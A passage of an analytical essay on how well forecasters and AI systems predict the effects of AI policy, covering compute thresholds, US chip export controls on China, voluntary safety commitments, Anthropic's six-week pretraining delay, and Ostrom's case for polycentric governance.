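Even the practitioners forecast only an average, which doesn't tell an official which letter to send. Milkman and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, tested 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. Outside judges failed to predict which would work best. This is roughly what Hayek's argument implies for options that differ only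 in detail, and it suggests that officials would struggle to rank ten versions of a reporting rule without testing them.

Training in social science does not seem to help much with predicting broader trends either. Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, asked 86 teams for monthly forecasts of measures such as political polarisation and life satisfaction over a year. On average, the teams did no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public, or than simple statistical models such as a historical mean or a straight line. The better teams knew the subject, used simpler models and relied on past data. But Lucas would expect past data to mislead forecasters when a rule is new.

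### Why "nothing will pass" scores so well

Forecasts of adoption are easier to check, and forecasters usually score them with the Brier score. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, defines it as

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

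The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects forecasts on policy questions, asked whether the US federal government would enact legislation before 1 January 2026 that substantively regulates AI or authorises its regulation. In early December 2025 the crowd put the chance at 1%. If no such law passed, the forecast's squared error is (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001, close to the perfect score of 0.

The crowd's score does not show that it understood AI legislation. Suppose Congress passes an AI law in one year out of twenty. A forecaster who says 1% every year scores 0.0001 in nineteen of them and (0.01 − 1)² = 0.9801 in the other, for an average of 0.049. A second forecaster narrows the date down to four years, including the right one, says 50% in each of those and 1% in the rest, and averages 0.050. The second forecaster is overconfident, and the score correctly penalises that, but a company or agency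 that has to prepare for the law would much prefer the second forecast.

A correct forecast that a bill will not pass also leaves out most of what a policy designer needs to know, such as what the law would do if it did pass. And a government can act without Congress, as the Commerce Department did in June. The same crowd forecast whether the United States would introduce new or expanded export controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights in 2025. Its estimate fell 46 points between the end of July and early December, to 10%. Some of that fall probably reflects only the approaching deadline. Less than six months after the question closed, the department extended its controls to Anthropic's models. A company that had read the 10% as the chance of new controls at any time, rather than by the end of 2025, would have been badly prepared.

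Whether a forecast is judged accurate also depends on how the question is worded. Blum's *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (2026) reports that Congress gave the AI boom a major boost on 1 December 2026 by passing a bill that speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. The bill was awaiting the president's signature when Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026) appeared three days later. A forecast that Congress would pass nothing on AI in 2026 could be judged right because Congress regulated no models, or wrong because the bill makes data centres easier to build. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten put the chance of a federal AI safety statute or executive order in 2026 at anything from 5% to 80%, depending on what the judges would count.

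*Legal AI Predictions 2025 for the U.S.*, from the Laboratory of Law and Artificial Intelligence at the Universidad Panamericana in Mexico, contains the largest scored set of predictions. It grades 141 predictions by 68 people as 78 correct, 42 partly correct and 21 incorrect. The forecasters were right 55% of the time if partly correct predictions count as wrong, and 85% if they count as right. The predictions averaged only 3.1 out of 5 for specificity, and they didn't include the probabilities needed to compute a Brier score.

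The laboratory scored best on regulation. The successes it highlights are its predictions that Congress would do nothing, that the states would be active, and that the new administration would revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump had promised to do during the campaign. These predictions were sensible, but they mostly extended what was already visible. The scorecard is decent evidence that informed people can foresee the general direction of AI politics a year ahead, but very weak evidence that they can foresee a particular rule.

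### Progress in AI itself

The effect of an AI rule also depends on what models can do by the time it applies. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gathered forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in AI, nuclear war or other dangers, and some were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

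| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts did only slightly better, at 0.84. Policymakers would want to consult these same groups about a compute threshold meant to last five years.

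In the same tournament, forecasters were too optimistic about clean energy, so their misses on AI don't show that they are too conservative about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. The four misses on AI are also not independent evidence, because models that improve at mathematics tend to improve at other things too. One wrong belief about the pace of AI could account for all of them.

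But the error has persisted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, lists among recent misses a forecast from that summer that gave AI a 5% chance of solving, within the year, one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. In AI, unusually, people who reasoned from big ideas such as scaling laws have done better.

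Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumes no change and one that continues the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than its typical member's, but still did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy and their views about long-term dangers. So a good record on short-term questions does not, so far, help settle disagreements like the one between Hubinger and LeCun about extinction.

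### AI systems as forecasters

AI has meanwhile become good at forecasting other things. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2026 they shared 99 questions, on matters such as Tesla's deliveries and the price of petrol. As Metaculus explains, the score for a question that resolves "yes" is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

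so a negative number means that the bots gave less probability to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, which on yes-or-no questions corresponds to about 18% less. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25, or about 1% less. By the summer the gap was down to 0.26 points, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

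That same summer, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark.

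Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the last result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but some of its objections are good. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the forecasters mostly worked alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. The institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time. The Metaculus contests use fresh human forecasts and produce about the same result, so I would not put much weight on the age of the forecasts alone.

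A more serious worry for policy is that AI models may copy their forecasts from prediction markets. Forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. When the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions, the system matched the market, and its explanations cited market trackers as a main source. Relying on markets is a sensible way to forecast interest rates, but it doesn't help with a proposed rule that has no prediction market.

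Predicting the results of experiments is a more relevant test. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, which matched or beat human forecasters, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies that it could not have seen in training. This suggests skill at ranking effects, which the judges of the gym programmes lacked. But predictions exactly three times the real effects would have a correlation of 1, so a high correlation is little evidence that GPT-4 predicted the sizes of the effects accurately. Skill at predicting how people answer a survey after reading something also may not carry over to predicting how companies respond to a new law, because companies have lawyers,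 competitors and a lot of money at stake.

### Rules with no precedent

Most forecasting contest questions ask whether something will happen within a few months. Someone designing a rule that nobody has tried needs to answer a conditional question, such as how many serious incidents there will be if a licensing law passes. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers there expect gradual improvement but think the systems still trail the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

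Even an accurate conditional forecast could mislead a policy designer. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that attacks using AI will be more common if the Commerce Department reimposes its controls on Anthropic. The controls may not be the cause, because the department is most likely to reimpose them just after learning of a dangerous flaw. Isolating their effect would require comparing scenarios that share the same flaw, rival models and news, and differ only in whether the controls are reimposed. Ten such yes-or-no circumstances give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel, but an AI system could produce a forecast for each at modest cost. At least one company already attempts something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works.

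A policy can also be only partly unprecedented. The June order was a new use of export controls, but companies had obeyed direct government orders before. Forecasters can probably use older cases to predict the effects that resemble them, such as compliance and cost. Older cases help much less in predicting the effect on risk, which also depends on AI progress, the subject both people and machines have forecast least accurately. According to the institute's researchers, telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress does not fix this, because it just raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out what would follow.

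The institute is now trying to measure causal forecasting in Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game and play on from it many times, with and without a single change, and compare the outcomes. Nobody can do this with a real policy. The results may apply only partly to AI law, because a law changes the rules people act under, while a different move in Freeciv leaves the game's rules unchanged.

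## What happened when AI rules met their targets

Nobody can rerun a real policy, so evidence about AI rules has to come from those that governments and companies have already tried. Four have enough of a record to compare with what people expected: compute thresholds, US controls on chip exports to China, companies' voluntary safety commitments, and Anthropic's delay in training its next model. Few of the expectations included numbers, and most of those that did can't be checked until a later date.

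### Compute thresholds

Rules with a compute threshold measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. American rules have mostly set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 executive order used this threshold to define which developers had to report to the government, and the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 used it to define which models fell under export controls. California's law SB 53 uses it now.

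Computation is only a proxy for risk, but regulators can use it before a model exists, because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take but cannot know what the model will be able to do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that courts and regulators might treat the amount of computation used in training as a sign of risk even where no law sets a threshold.

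Two forecasts estimated how many models would exceed these thresholds. One, completed at the Centre for the Governance of AI in April 2025, put the number above 10²⁵ FLOP at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence, and the number above 10²⁶ at between 45 and 148. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, counted only models it considers notable and expected about 30 above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The first was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

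The early counts are compatible with this. GPT-4 became the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30, or about 14 a year. To reach 103 by the end of 2028, developers would have to add about 21 a year from then on, a fairly modest acceleration.

Even counting the models above the threshold takes some guesswork, because many developers don't publish how much computation they used. To find candidates from lesser-known companies, Epoch AI looked for models whose test scores matched those of the weakest models known to be above the threshold, such as the original GPT-4 and Inflection-2. Like the threshold itself, this search relies on a correlation between ability and training computation, so it will tend to miss a very large model that performs poorly. It also can't show whether developers are stopping just below the threshold, as Goodhart's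 law would suggest, because it only looks for models above it.

Both forecasts extrapolate spending and technology and depend little on how companies respond to the rule, which is probably why they have a decent chance of being right. They also don't need to be very precise to be useful to a regulator, especially one with a fixed staff. Under a fixed threshold, the workload grows every year. If the threshold instead moved with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, according to the April forecast.

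The American half of the April forecast assumed that the AI Diffusion Framework would take effect. About three weeks after the forecast appeared, the Trump administration withdrew the framework, days before companies would have had to comply. The number of models above 10²⁶ may still turn out as forecast, but it is no longer the number of models the framework covers.

In Europe the rule survived, but it is unclear whether computation still tracks risk. Developers used to improve models mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. More of the gains now come from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, and from inference, the computation a model uses while answering. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the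 company put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model.

Shifting computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning affects the rules differently from shifting it to inference. The AI Act counts the cumulative computation used for training, and SB 53 expressly includes reinforcement learning, so a developer who moves 10²⁴ FLOP from pretraining to reinforcement learning has the same total under either rule. Neither rule counts inference. A company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, run it a hundred times longer on each answer, and outperform some models above the European threshold while staying below it.

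There is little reason to think OpenAI changed its methods to avoid a rule. GPT-5 was the stronger model, and reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to achieve that performance. But an observer who saw only the falling training figure might have thought OpenAI was evading a rule.

A newer proposal is more exposed to the same shift. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki lists progress outside pretraining among the difficulties. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the measure. They say one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, for example, and such a model would predict ordinary text badly. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued on 4 December 2026,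 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity limits would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A threshold on total training computation doesn't create that particular incentive.

### Controls on chip exports to China

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules are meant to limit China's supply of chips and therefore its computing power, so that its AI models arrive later or are weaker and pose less military risk. A few weeks before the first rules came out, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The best-known opposing forecast came from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who warned in 2023 that China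 would build its own chips if it could not buy American ones. Sullivan was stating an aim rather than making a forecast, and neither man gave a number or a date.

The evidence that the controls worked is strongest for the quantity of computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Huawei built it with its own Ascend chips for an estimated $6.4 billion. Epoch AI puts its capacity at about 7% of that of the world's largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and projects that it will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

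An H100-equivalent is a chip's peak operations per second divided by an H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. This measure probably overstates how useful Huawei's chips are in practice. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

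Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind and gets nearly three times as much computation out of each gigabyte, so its total output is about 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but the gap in computation per gigabyte widens to nine times, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

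The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, likewise calculates that even if Huawei's production grew a hundredfold by 2027, it would be less than half of Nvidia's. It also forecasts that if the controls were relaxed and China received three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, they would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese technology leaders seem to feel the shortage. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported in January 2026 that they were tempering expectations about overtaking the United States.

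Critics who say the controls backfired point to lost sales and the growth of China's chip industry. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20 chips in China in one quarter of 2025, although it had designed the H20 to comply with earlier controls. The article also quotes a Huawei executive as saying that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American curbs. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some, and suggests that the centre of the global AI ecosystem could move from the United States to China.

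More recent claims are consistent with this. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examined in August 2026 whether that was plausible. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. Running a model is much easier than training one, but it still takes up chips.

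Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The United States had begun requiring a licence for the H20 shortly before the quarter in which sales fell to zero, so the drop was at first the intended effect of the controls. It counts as a backfire only if the customers went to Huawei and stayed there. The Huawei executive had an obvious interest in making the claim. Hugging Face also notes that China's push for its own chips began years before the AI boom, so the controls may have sped it up without having caused it. Huang was right about the direction, but the backfire is small so far, since the output of China's chip industry is only about half a per cent of Nvidia's.

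Chinese models are much closer to their American rivals than Chinese chips are, which is a difficulty for defenders of the controls. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, puts the models six to seven months behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* compares the benchmark scores of the best Chinese open model with those of the best closed models on public sale, and estimates a gap of only about three months.

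A rough calculation shows how surprising this is. If ability depended only on training computation, and computation grew by a factor *g* each year, a developer with 1/*k* of the leader's computation would lag by

lag in years = ln *k* / ln *g*

With *g* = 4.5, the middle of the growth range that Kolt and colleagues cited, and *k* = 14, which is roughly the ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger, the lag would be about 21 months. (The logarithm explains why a large disadvantage in chips costs less time than one might expect. Each further step in ability takes several times as much computation, so falling behind by a factor of 14 means falling behind by less than two steps.)

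ChinaTalk attributes much of the difference to what it calls drafting, after the way a cyclist rides behind the leader to save energy. A company that trails by a few months can train its model on the outputs of an American model (distillation) and copy methods that others have already paid to test. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help, which means drafting removes about half of the lead.

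Smuggling is a rival explanation. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show how much smuggling explains. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China gets around the controls unless it makes sellers identify their customers.

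If smuggled chips explain the short lag, compliance was poor and better enforcement would lengthen the lag. If drafting explains it, the controls did restrict computation, but computation mattered less than the controls' supporters thought, and stricter policing of chips would do little about the copying. Both probably contribute. The controls have clearly limited China's supply of computation, but there is much less evidence that this kept Chinese models far behind.

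### Voluntary safety commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House, and nine more had joined by the following summer. The promises included testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and researching AI's risks to society. The agreement has no penalty for breaking a promise, so any effect has to come through reputation.

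Anthropic's chief executive has the most detailed theory of how that might happen, which he calls a "Race to the Top" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few do, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar influence. If the theory is right, good practices will spread without a law, and faster if a leading company adopts them.

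*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the commitments. The study divided the eight promises this way because they mix specific actions with general statements about the public interest. For example, one promise about societal risks includes a commitment to "advancing AI safety research", and the corresponding indicator measures whether the company does so. A company gets a 1 on an indicator if a search finds public documents good enough to show that it satisfied that part of the promise.

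The companies scored a little over half on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five, which disclosed something, must therefore have averaged about 54%.

These scores measure what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. A company may guard its model weights well and prefer not to describe its security measures. This could explain some of the zeros, although a company can disclose that an outside auditor has checked its security without helping an attacker. A document that satisfies the indicator may also describe work that the company does badly. Vague promises are easier to keep, because almost any company that publishes a paper on safety can claim to be advancing AI safety research.

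A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed anything. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had safety teams in 2023, and large companies have more staff to write the kind of document that earned points in the study. Nobody scored companies on the same 30 indicators before July 2023, and no later study has repeated the scoring. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic, the best of seven companies, a C+ in its summer 2025 edition, but the index is broader and relies on a panel of experts, so the two sets of results don't form a trend.

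In September 2026, OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising outside evaluators employee-level access, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later recommended similar steps for the industry. This is a small test of Amodei's theory of a race to the top, and the spread of the promise fits it. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect and the arrangement is expensive and annoying. So the theory did well at predicting who would make the promise, but less well at predicting how fully they would keep it. A promise is easy to make, and the pressure Amodei describes acts on what recruits and customers can see.

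### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted the time to protect the model's weights better and work on its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

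A day later, Lifland (2026) forecast the delay's effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which models how soon AI might automate AI research. In the project's model, the 42-day delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The main explanation is that Anthropic's research did not stop. The company's staff and existing models can keep running experiments and improving the models it already has, and what they learn by January goes into the new run. In the AI Futures Project's model, the pace of research depends mainly on the computation available for experiments. Starting pretraining later does not reduce that computation, and might even free some up for a few weeks.

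The figure also depends on what happens when a pause ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. At one, progress follows an underlying curve and a company that paused jumps back onto it, so the pause costs nothing in the end. At the other, progress resumes at the old rate and the company loses the whole time. If a company recovers a share *c* of the lost ground, then

delay = 42 days × (1 − *c*)

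Lifland's result corresponds to a *c* of about 0.94. A value of 0.5 would give three weeks. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the extremes and doesn't claim to know where.

A different model could give a larger number. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) infers from steady past trends that the length of task AI systems can complete grows in proportion to the growth of computation for training and experiments, so that if one growth rate halves, the other does too. On this theory, a complete six-week halt in the growth of computation would delay progress by six weeks. Anthropic postponed only one run, so the theory does not imply the full six weeks here. The paper notes that its assumptions rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software at an accelerating rate without more chips. Someone who expects that kind of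 acceleration has reason to care less about the date of any one training run.

Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger models. In Lifland's modelling, this has a larger effect than the six-week measure. He finds that if the company kept it up through the whole period of accelerating research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. If Congress required every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, as Amodei wants, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

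Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model separately and estimated that the 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The waiting period has a larger effect than the pretraining delay because it applies to each new AI model, while the pretraining delay happens once. Gould and Bostock explain that its effect is still limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their agreement with Lifland suggests that the arithmetic is right, but it isn't independent evidence, since any flaw in the shared model would affect both results.

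Restricting research itself has a much larger modelled effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies spend at most 15% of their computation on making models more capable, compared with 64% in its illustration of a company today. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would gain a year. In a modified version of the project's model, cutting all research computation to a tenth slows progress about sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Like the earlier figure of two to three days, these results suggest that progress in this family of models depends mainly on how much research is done, and hardly at all on the timing of training runs.

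Amodei's and Lifland's claims about the size of the delay are compatible because they concern different effects. Amodei was describing how the delay weakens Anthropic's position in the race. A company with a three-month lead, for example, loses half of it if it is delayed by six weeks. Lifland was estimating when dangerous capabilities will arrive, and a delay at Anthropic does not directly affect that date if a rival develops them first.

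The stated purpose of the delay was to give Anthropic time for security and alignment, not to slow progress, and no public measure shows how much either has improved. In a comment on the forum LessWrong under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley pointed out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That might matter more than the delay itself, and a model of the pretraining delay alone would not capture it.

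Outsiders cannot even confirm that the delay took place. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The best evidence for the delay is that the company had already disclosed one of "more than a month" in its October filing to sell shares, where a false statement carries legal risk. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, which doesn't suggest that investors saw a heavy cost, but a stock index was adding the company that same day, so index funds had to buy the shares.

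### Why none of these is a clean test

| Intervention | Prediction | Result by December 2026 | Link that failed or remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | 103–306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45–148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028 | More than 30 above 10²⁵ by June 2025, compatible with the forecast | Adoption, for the withdrawn US framework; final outcome, as inference adds ability that the rules don't count |
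| Chip export controls | Sullivan's aim: as large a lead as possible. Huang: China will build its own chips | Huawei makes chips, but Nvidia's output is about 200 times as large; Chinese models trail by roughly three to seven months | Compliance, if smuggling explains the short lag; final outcome, if drafting does |
| Voluntary commitments | Amodei: good practices spread through reputation | Average score a little over half, best score 83%, 17% on protecting weights | Compliance, as far as public documents reveal it |
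| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Lifland: dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later | Not yet observable, since the delay runs until January | None yet; the change in behaviour is hard to verify |

The results column shows only what happened with each intervention in place, and in each case the obvious comparison for estimating what would have happened without it is flawed.

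To estimate a threshold's effect, one could compare models just above 10²⁵ FLOP with models just below it, assuming they are otherwise alike. This works well when people cannot choose their side of the threshold, but developers can, and those with the most to fear from the rule have the strongest reason to stay below it. Any difference in safety between the two groups would therefore partly reflect which developers chose each side.

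The effect of the chip controls is hard to measure because there is no China without them to use as a comparison. One could extend China's pre-2022 trend, but ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the month after the controls began, and changed how much everyone wanted to spend on AI. A six-month lag might mean the controls failed, if the lag would have been the same without them, or succeeded, if Chinese companies would otherwise have caught up. ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months doesn't resolve this, because it assumes controls that were drafted differently rather than no controls at all.

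Any difference between companies that signed the White House commitments and companies that didn't would mostly reflect who chose to sign, because the signers expected to look good and the others had less to show or less to gain. Comparing OpenAI in 2025 with OpenAI in 2022 would be better, but in those years it also released ChatGPT, hired thousands of people and prepared for the AI Act, any of which could have led it to publish more about safety. The delay has no comparison case, because no otherwise identical company started training in November. Even if everyone agrees on when dangerous capabilities arrive, nobody will be able to tell whether the delay made them arrive three days later.

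The interventions also overlap. Anthropic has signed the voluntary commitments, and the model it plans to start training in January will very likely exceed both compute thresholds. Chinese companies working under the chip controls will try to learn from that model once it is on sale. If American companies hold their models back for longer, ChinaTalk expects Chinese companies to have less to copy, so their lag might stay the same or grow. An analyst who looked only at chips would then credit the export controls with an effect that came from slower releases.

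## Polycentric governance: what several centres of decision can and cannot do

When several authorities regulate the same AI companies, analysts struggle to tell which rule had which effect. Some political scientists still see this overlap as a protection. They argue that if nobody can reliably predict what a rule will do, it is safer for several authorities to try different rules than for one authority to try a single rule everywhere.

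### What makes an arrangement polycentric

The idea of polycentric governance comes from a 1961 article on American cities by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren. Reformers thought the many overlapping local governments of a typical metropolitan area were chaotic and wanted to merge them. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren called such an area polycentric because it had many formally independent centres of decision. They left it to research to establish whether the centres worked together as a system. The centres would do so if they took account of one another by competing, cooperating under contracts, or taking their disputes to a common body such as a court.

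Polycentric governance is governance by several decision centres that are partly independent, overlap and take account of one another. It differs from decentralisation, which moves decisions to lower levels. A ministry that lets its regional offices decide, but can overrule them, has decentralised without creating independent centres. Federalism, in which a constitution divides power between a national government and states, is one kind of polycentric governance. But a polycentric system can also include companies, standards bodies and private associations whose areas of responsibility cross state borders.

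Fragmentation is the hardest arrangement to tell apart from polycentric governance. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines fragmentation as a patchwork of organisations that deal with the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. A polycentric system can also fit that description, but it differs from a fragmented one in that its organisations respond to one another.

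Ostrom's *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons* uses Maine's lobster fishery to show how large and small centres of decision can work together. Groups of fishers from each harbour control who may set traps in their waters. The state protects the breeding stock, for example by banning the capture of lobsters with eggs, and leaves the harbours to decide how many people may fish. When stocks were very low in the late 1920s and many harbours could not enforce their rules, the state threatened to close the fishery. Compliance improved and stocks had recovered by the late 1930s.

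Blomquist and Schröder write in *Seeing Polycentrically* that many types of governance qualify as polycentric, so the success of one polycentric arrangement is only weak evidence about how another will perform.

### Three authorities on one coast

Ostrom makes the case for several centres with an imaginary row of fisheries along a coast:

1. Every change of policy has some chance of failing, and its designers cannot tell beforehand which changes will fail.
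2. If several authorities design their rules independently, their mistakes will seldom coincide.
3. If the fisheries are separable, meaning that a failure in one does not cause failure in the others, each mistake damages only one part of the coast.
4. Therefore dividing the coast among several authorities makes a failure of the whole coast much less likely.

Suppose each policy change fails with probability 1/10. A single agency then fails the whole coast one time in ten. Three independent authorities all fail together with probability (1/10)³, or 1/1000. (*Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons* prints this as 1/100, which would be right for two authorities.)

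If the three authorities have equal stretches of coast, the expected share under a failed rule is still 10%, the same as with one agency. But the failures usually come one at a time. There is a 24.3% chance that exactly one authority fails, a 2.7% chance that two do and a 0.1% chance that all three do. This is an improvement if losing the whole coast at once is more than three times as bad as losing a third of it. That seems likely for fish, because a ruined fishery can recover with stock from its neighbours.

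Several authorities should also learn faster than one, since three can produce three results in the time one produces one. They can also compare results from the same year to separate the effect of a rule from that of a bad season that hit everybody. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) predicts that several centres of AI governance would have the same advantage, and calls for standard measures so that the centres can compare results. But once all the authorities have copied the rule that worked best, they share any hidden flaw in it and are no longer independent.

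Even a moderate loss of independence removes most of the protection. Suppose that half the time a common cause, such as a faulty estimate of fish stocks that all three authorities rely on, gives them all the same result. The chance that all three fail is then

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0505

or about 1/20, which is fifty times as high as before. More authorities would hardly help, because the common cause alone contributes 5%. Reducing the common cause from half the time to a quarter of the time would help a good deal more, lowering the risk to about 2.6%.

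If the fisheries are not separable, dividing the coast can do harm. Suppose a mistake by any one authority would let in a parasite that kills fish along the entire coast. Everyone is safe only if all three authorities succeed, so the risk is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With a single agency, the risk would be 10%.

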